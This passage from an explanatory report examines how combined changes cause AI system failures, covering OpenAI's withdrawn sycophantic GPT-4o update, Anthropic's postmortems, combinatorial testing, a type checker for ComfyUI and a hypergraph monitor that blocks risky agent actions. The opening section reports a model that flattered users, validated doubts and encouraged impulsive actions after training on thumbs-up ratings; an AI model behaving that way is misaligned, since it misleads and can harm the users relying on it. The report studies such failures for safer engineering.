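### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

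OpenAI typically tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model and tests that model before release. This update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The relative weights of the different rewards affect how the model behaves after reinforcement learning.

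OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose an honest answer scores 0.30 more than a flattering one, and three changes each add 0.12 to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer leads by 0.18 after one change and by 0.06 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, so training favours it. The effects on the scores add up, but the ranking reverses only when their total passes 0.30.

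The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said that all the changes affected rewards in this way. It calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". The thumbs-up reward might have been enough by itself, so the update is a plausible but unproven example of a compositional failure. OpenAI could test this by training eight models, one for each combination of three changes, but its account includes no such comparison.

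OpenAI did test the finished combination. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so it would have been a poor way to detect that the model was pleasing people too much. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

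The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI estimated in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days could affect a great many conversations.

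Outsiders could see that the model flattered users, but not why. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. The thumbs-up reward also created what Hopkins and colleagues call a cycle, in which the model's answers influence users' ratings, which influence the next model's answers. Anyone who knew this could have foreseen a risk of flattery, since people often reward agreement, but predicting how strong the flattery would be was much harder. OpenAI's account is the only published evidence of what happened during training.

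### Anthropic's overlapping faults

A model can get worse even when nobody has changed its weights. In August 2025, users began complaining about the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The company traced the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Main correction |
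|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers sometimes produced stray foreign characters or errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave wrong results | 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The wrong setting and the routing fault were each a fault in one component, but an interaction made the routing fault much worse. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system spread work among servers. The change misrouted many more short requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The change would not have caused this harm if the routing had been correct.

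The third fault had a longer history. Claude's software chooses each token at random from the most probable ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround. The token disappeared because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The difference in rounding meant that they could give different results for which token was most probable, much as the programs in the VeXact experiments calculated different probabilities.

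In August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), the engineers corrected the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the shortcut for finding probable tokens. As with the improved transcriber that produced unfamiliar spellings, correcting one component made the system worse because another component had compensated for a mistake.

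The hidden fault was in a single component. The engineers eventually reproduced it in a separate piece of code, but an ordinary test of the component could have missed it. The fault occurred only with certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. It could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. An engineer would have struggled to predict this from a specification.

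Anthropic gives several reasons why it took weeks to find the causes. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. The dates and percentages come from Anthropic, and no outsider could have measured how many requests went to the wrong server.

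Anthropic published a similar report in April 2026 about Claude Code, its programming agent. There were again three overlapping problems, but these were in the harness around the models. The blog gu-log (2026) quotes the company as saying that it lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. That change was deliberate, but a bug followed on 26 March. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it at every later turn as well. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

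Anthropic attributed the remaining problem to a combination of changes to Claude's prompt. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to make Claude's answers less wordy. Together with the other changes, the instruction made Claude worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it four days later. It is unclear whether the instruction alone would have been harmless.

The technology publication InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public one, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality after the prompt changes. Small declines are hard to distinguish from chance. If an agent normally completes 70% of tasks, a tester would need to run about 1,900 separate tasks on each version for a fall of three percentage points to be twice its standard error. Running both versions on the same tasks would usually reduce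 this number.

Some outside evidence in this case comes from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 files from Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had become more likely to edit code before studying it. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report did not confirm all her claims, though many of the symptoms matched. She could see a decline in her records but not which change in the harness had caused it.

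### Divided ownership or complexity?

OpenAI controlled the whole process that produced its sycophantic model, and Anthropic controlled almost all of the software behind its faults, so such failures can happen without divided ownership. The main exception was the faulty shortcut, which came from the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for the TPU chips. Anthropic worked with the compiler's engineers on a repair, but it didn't have to wait for them because it could switch to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. In the graph model's terms, Anthropic could reverse an upstream problem by changing its own component.

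A company that owns every stage may have nobody who sees them all. At Anthropic, engineers could not freely read users' conversations, and staff tested versions of Claude Code that the public did not have. Hopkins and colleagues note that one organisation can contain several semi-autonomous divisions, so interactions can remain hidden within a company too.

Single ownership mattered more for repair. OpenAI began restoring the old model four days after it started releasing the new one. A company that had built its own product on the new model could have added an instruction against flattery, but it could have restored the old model only if OpenAI still offered it.

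In Tempe, divided ownership helps explain why the car had no working backup. Uber needed Volvo's cooperation to make the two braking systems compatible, and a single manufacturer might have fixed the conflict earlier. But both companies already knew about it, and Uber alone was responsible for the classifier, the discarded positions and the delayed braking.

Some of the apparent unpredictability was a failure to act on warnings. Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, and OpenAI released its update despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic's case is less clear, because the early complaints it received were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. None of these warnings identified the exact failure, but they gave the companies reasons to investigate further before anyone understood the cause.

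Complexity and weak tests therefore explain more of these failures than divided ownership does. But three cases can't show how common each cause is, and failures within one company are more likely to be publicly documented. These three have detailed accounts because a federal investigator or the company that ran the system could examine most of the stages. If one company's transcriber and another's language model together produce a dangerous note, neither company may have enough access to work out what happened. The hospital might record it as an ordinary mistake without anyone writing a postmortem.

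## Testing combinations and tracing failures

A company that can see every component of its agent still has to decide which combinations to test. Suppose the agent has ten saved memories, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools. There are 100 ways to pair a memory with a prompt, 100 ways to pair a memory with a tool, and 100 ways to pair a prompt with a tool. There are also 1,000 ways to take one of each. With *n* items of each type, the number of combinations is

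3*n*² + *n*³

The number of combinations is 1,300 for *n* = 10 and 1,030,000 for *n* = 100. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the harness experiments, use this count to argue that testing every combination is impractical. At one minute per test, testing the larger agent would take almost two years. Each new tool would add (1 + *n*)² − 1 = 10,200 combinations.

The formula understates the problem because it leaves out combinations of two memories or two tools. Also, a combination that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another.

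### Covering many combinations with one test

Combinatorial interaction testing saves effort by making each test cover many combinations. For example, an app with three settings that can each be on or off has eight versions, but these four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Memory | Filter | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
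| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on among their rows. The saving is much larger in bigger systems. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs that each have 10 possible values. The device has 10²⁰ possible combinations of settings, but each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 pairs of values. One program covers all the pairs in 180 tests. Covering every combination of four values would take roughly 20,000 tests.

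This method reliably finds a fault only if the fault needs no more conditions than the tests cover in combination. If the app fails only when all three settings are on, it will pass all four tests in the table. A different set of four tests, with all three settings on in one test and only one setting on in each of the others, also covers every pair and would catch the failure. But a tester aiming only to cover pairs has no reason to prefer that set.

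Kuhn and colleagues therefore looked at how many conditions it takes to trigger real failures. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, says on its web page *Combinatorial testing* that nobody has since found a failure that needs more than six.

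Simple failures may be overrepresented in the evidence. The medical-device study began with 342 recalls, but 233 of the reports did not contain enough information to count the conditions, and complicated failures are probably harder to describe. Testing all pairs also worked less well for some kinds of fault. In software that planned a NASA spacecraft's operations, it found over 80% of the planning faults in two categories but only about half of the faults in the engine and the interfaces.

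### Does this work for language models?

Kuhn and colleagues recommend covering combinations of four to six conditions, and the failures that Zhang and colleagues found with three updates are consistent with that. The harness experiments tested no more than three updates, so they can't show whether agents also have failures that need seven.

Two limits of the method give better reasons for doubt. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective when a program's behaviour depends on sequences of events, and agents often work through long sequences. It also needs inputs with a short list of possible values. Testers can divide a continuous input, such as a patient's age, into a few groups and expect the program to treat all values within a group alike. This is much harder with prompts, since two prompts that mean the same to a person may produce different answers. A tutorial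 by SBA Research (2019) lists timing and the grouping of values among the method's unsolved problems even for ordinary software.

Randomness increases the number of tests needed. If a combination fails in 10% of runs, a tester needs to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, which turns 180 tests into 5,220.

Ordinary faults need few conditions because programmers tend to write simple rules. A rule such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is low" has two conditions, and rules with seven are rare. This may also not apply to a language model, whose answer can depend on every word of its input, so there is less reason to expect a limit of six conditions.

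Testing this way is still worthwhile because it covers many combinations that testing one change at a time would miss. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" for ordinary software, but a developer should not claim that for an agent.

### Checking handoffs before the system runs

Another approach is to look for incompatible components before running anything. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies ComfyUI, a program in which people build image and video generators by connecting components, shown as boxes on a screen. Different developers wrote many of these components. ComfyUI compares the labels at each connection, so it won't let a user connect an output labelled "image" to an input labelled "model". But the label "model" does not specify which family of models a component works with.

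In one example, a user applies a style add-on made for the image model SDXL to the older model SD1.5. By coincidence, 486 of the add-on's 2,364 blocks of numbers have the same names as layers in the older model, so the add-on loads without an error. But it barely changes the image, and the user gets no message explaining why.

The researchers had a language model classify all 8,766 issues and 1,368 discussion threads in ComfyUI's GitHub repository. It identified 753 reports of incompatibilities that the label check could not detect. These made up 8.3% of all issues and 20.9% of the issues that reported a failure during a run. Of the 753 failures, 237 (31.5%) were silent, meaning the run finished normally but the output was wrong or degraded.

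Many of these are compositional failures, since the same model and add-on would each work with compatible components. The percentages are shares of reports, so they don't measure how often runs fail. Silent failures are probably undercounted because users may not notice them. On a sample of reports, labels from four other language models largely matched the first model's, but people might have labelled the reports differently.

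Ma and colleagues then built a checker called ComfyTy. It uses a schema for each component that specifies what the component accepts and how its output depends on its input. ComfyTy turns the schemas and the connections between components into equations, and rejects the design if the equations have no solution. In the example, the add-on's family is SDXL and the model's is SD1.5, but the schema of the component that joins them requires the two families to be compatible. The equations therefore have no solution, and ComfyTy warns the user before the run. A typical check takes about 5 milliseconds.

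The table shows how many designs ComfyTy rejected. ComfyUI's own check accepted all the faulty ones.

| Designs | Number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With faults added by the researchers | 500 | 332 (66%) |
| Rebuilt from users' reports of crashes | 88 | 64 (73%) |
| Rebuilt from users' reports of silent failures | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Official designs that work | 765 | 0 |

ComfyTy did worst on silent failures, where users most need help, although the sample of 20 was small. It also depends heavily on the right schemas. When the researchers removed the schemas for half of the component types, 48.0% of the components in the designs still had one, but ComfyTy repeated only 17.7% of its earlier detections. A component without a schema also prevents ComfyTy from comparing the components on either side of it. If one supplier publishes no schema, ComfyTy can therefore miss a conflict between two other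 companies' products.

Language-model pipelines could use similar checks for some handoffs. If a transcriber's schema specified doses in micrograms and the note-writer's specified milligrams, a checker could reject the connection. Cesarano and Monperrus describe other requirements a schema could include. For example, a search index works only with the model that converted its documents into numbers, but an operator who updates that model may get worse results without any error message. A checker can't catch the missing "not" in the medical scribe's transcript, however, because "stop the tablets" and "do not stop the tablets" are both valid text.

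### Checking combinations as an agent uses them

An agent may never use two updates together during a test, so Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks the agent's next action only when the agent is using a risky combination of updates.

The monitor stores possible interactions in a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join more than two items. In the bank example, a link would join the prompt that lists Bob to the memory that lists the BoA account. When the harness changes, the monitor searches the part of the hypergraph near the change for new combinations, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. During a task, the monitor tracks which items are in use. Once every item in a link is in use for the same decision, a safety checker examines the agent's next action and can block it.

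The next table compares this monitor with checking every action and with SHE, an existing method that retests the whole harness after an update. The first four rows give the number of failures with two updates.

| | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22 of 157 | 2 of 11 | 19 of 1,243 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
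| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of actions the monitor checked | 33.6% | 20.1% | 24.6% |
| Extra seconds per task, checking every action | 103.9 | 139.5 | 80.5 |
| Extra seconds per task, monitor | 32.5 | 28.1 | 19.8 |

With the monitor, failures fell to at most 1.27% of comparisons on any benchmark. Checking every action reduced failures only slightly more and took much longer. SHE missed 12 of the 43 failures, perhaps because its test tasks did not trigger them.

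A company would probably get worse results than these, because the safety checker used each benchmark's criteria for unsafe behaviour, which were also used to count failures. In the bank example, the monitor might detect the combination, but the checker would have no written rule requiring it to block Bob's payment.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many tasks the agent completed without any protection, so it is unclear how much the protection reduced task completion. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, which they could check by rerunning the agent without the monitor.

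To use this method, a company also needs access to the harness and an action it can block. The method works better for an agent that makes payments than for a medical scribe, whose mistakes are sentences in a note.

### Recording what went into each answer

When a failure gets past testing, someone has to find the cause. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) proposed "decision provenance", which means recording the chain of inputs that led to a decision and the effects that followed, including across organisations.

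Cesarano and Monperrus propose something similar for AI products. The software would label every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, search index and filter that produced it, along with the settings for choosing words. In their example, a question-answering system's answers get worse during two weeks in which its owners update the search index, tighten a filter and edit the prompt. The usual dashboards show only that the system is fast and reports few errors. With version labels, the owners could check whether the bad answers began with the new index, filter or prompt.

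But if all three changes went live on the same night, every answer came from either three old versions or three new ones, so the labels can't show which change did the damage. The owners would then have to rerun old questions with different combinations of versions, much as Nushi and colleagues repaired one part of a captioning system at a time. They can do this only if the old versions still exist. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend keeping a list of the exact versions that worked together, but point out that a customer who rents a model can't force the provider to keep an old version running.

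Records also help people trace a problem forwards. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to all the models developers had built from it.

Even a complete record may be wrong. Engineers can check ordinary software by building it again from the same code and comparing the two files. Training a model twice normally produces different weights, so an outsider can't use this test to confirm that a supplier trained a model the way it claims. The supplier can sign its records, but customers still have to trust that the supplier recorded the truth.

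### A control loop for a sepsis alert

Analysts can use System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) before any failure occurs, as the mental-health chatbot example showed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, developed STPA with John Thomas from the idea that safety depends on adequate control of each part of a system. Rismani and colleagues used it to analyse three systems, including a Dutch program that would warn doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

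Analysts begin by drawing a loop. The doctor is the controller, and the baby's diagnosis and treatment are the process she controls. Ordering a blood test is one of her control actions. The alert and the baby's visible symptoms give her feedback. Her "process model" is her understanding of the baby's condition and of what the alert means.

The analysts then describe each unsafe control action by naming the controller, the action, what goes wrong with it, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. One description here would be "the doctor orders the blood test too late when the baby has sepsis but few symptoms, which leads to a missed diagnosis".

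Finally, they ask how this could happen. The program might fail to give a warning, which is a fault in one component. The doctor might also misunderstand the program and treat the absence of a warning as proof that the baby is well. Suppose doctors alone would catch 80 of 100 cases in time and the program alone would catch 70. If they miss cases independently and doctors act on either source, together they catch 94. If doctors start to wait for a warning, they catch only 70, which is 10 fewer than without the program, even though the program works exactly as specified. The hospital could respond by training doctors not to rely on the absence of a warning and by monitoring how often they order tests without one.

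The loop would look different if the hospital required doctors to follow the alert, because the program would then partly control the doctor. To draw the diagram, the analysts have to find out whether the hospital intends to require this.

Rismani and colleagues also analysed how developers build the program. The data team might choose measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. For example, if doctors order a certain test only when they suspect sepsis, the program could learn to treat the order as a warning sign. It would look accurate on old records, but in the hospital it would warn doctors about babies they were already worried about.

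STPA therefore covers people and organisations, which the ComfyUI checker and the hypergraph monitor leave out. But it lists possible failures without estimating their probabilities, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive. It also requires information from people who know the system, so an analyst whose suppliers refuse to talk would have to leave parts of the diagram blank. The lead author spoke to developers for the two medical projects, and held eight interviews and a workshop to study image generators.

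### What suppliers have to disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must allow those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its release date, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

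Most of these items describe the model by itself. The annex also covers how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, where this applies, but a provider can't describe how its model will behave with prompts and filters that its customers haven't written yet. Cesarano and Monperrus make the same criticism of voluntary documents, such as "model cards" and "dataset cards", which describe single components without connecting them.

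Article 25 is more useful for interactions, although it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The company responsible for such a system must agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Technical access could let the company test the components together, and documentation is no substitute for those tests.

Documents about single components could still be more useful. The supplier of a note-writing model could report how the model handles transcripts with missing words as well as perfect ones. The supplier could also list the transcribers it has tested the model with and announce changes in advance. The scribe's developer would still have to test her own combination, but she would have a better idea of where to look for failures.

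Suppliers have reasons to keep some things secret. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, licences may forbid a supplier to disclose training data, its training methods may be trade secrets, and admitting a problem may expose it to lawsuits. Both articles of the AI Act protect trade secrets. Publishing the exact rules of a safety filter also makes the filter easier to evade. A hospital that saves every transcript to trace errors has more private conversations to protect.

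Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that suppliers make signed statements about specific facts without revealing everything behind them. A transcriber's maker could state that it did not train on a certain archive without listing all its training data. Customers would need a way to check this, perhaps an auditor who sees the full list and agrees to keep it confidential.

Much of the information that would help with interactions is not very sensitive. A version number, the date of the last change and the units of a dose reveal little about how a supplier trained its model, yet Fox and colleagues could not get even a version number. Suppliers have a stronger case for keeping training data or filter rules secret than for not telling a hospital when its transcriber changed.
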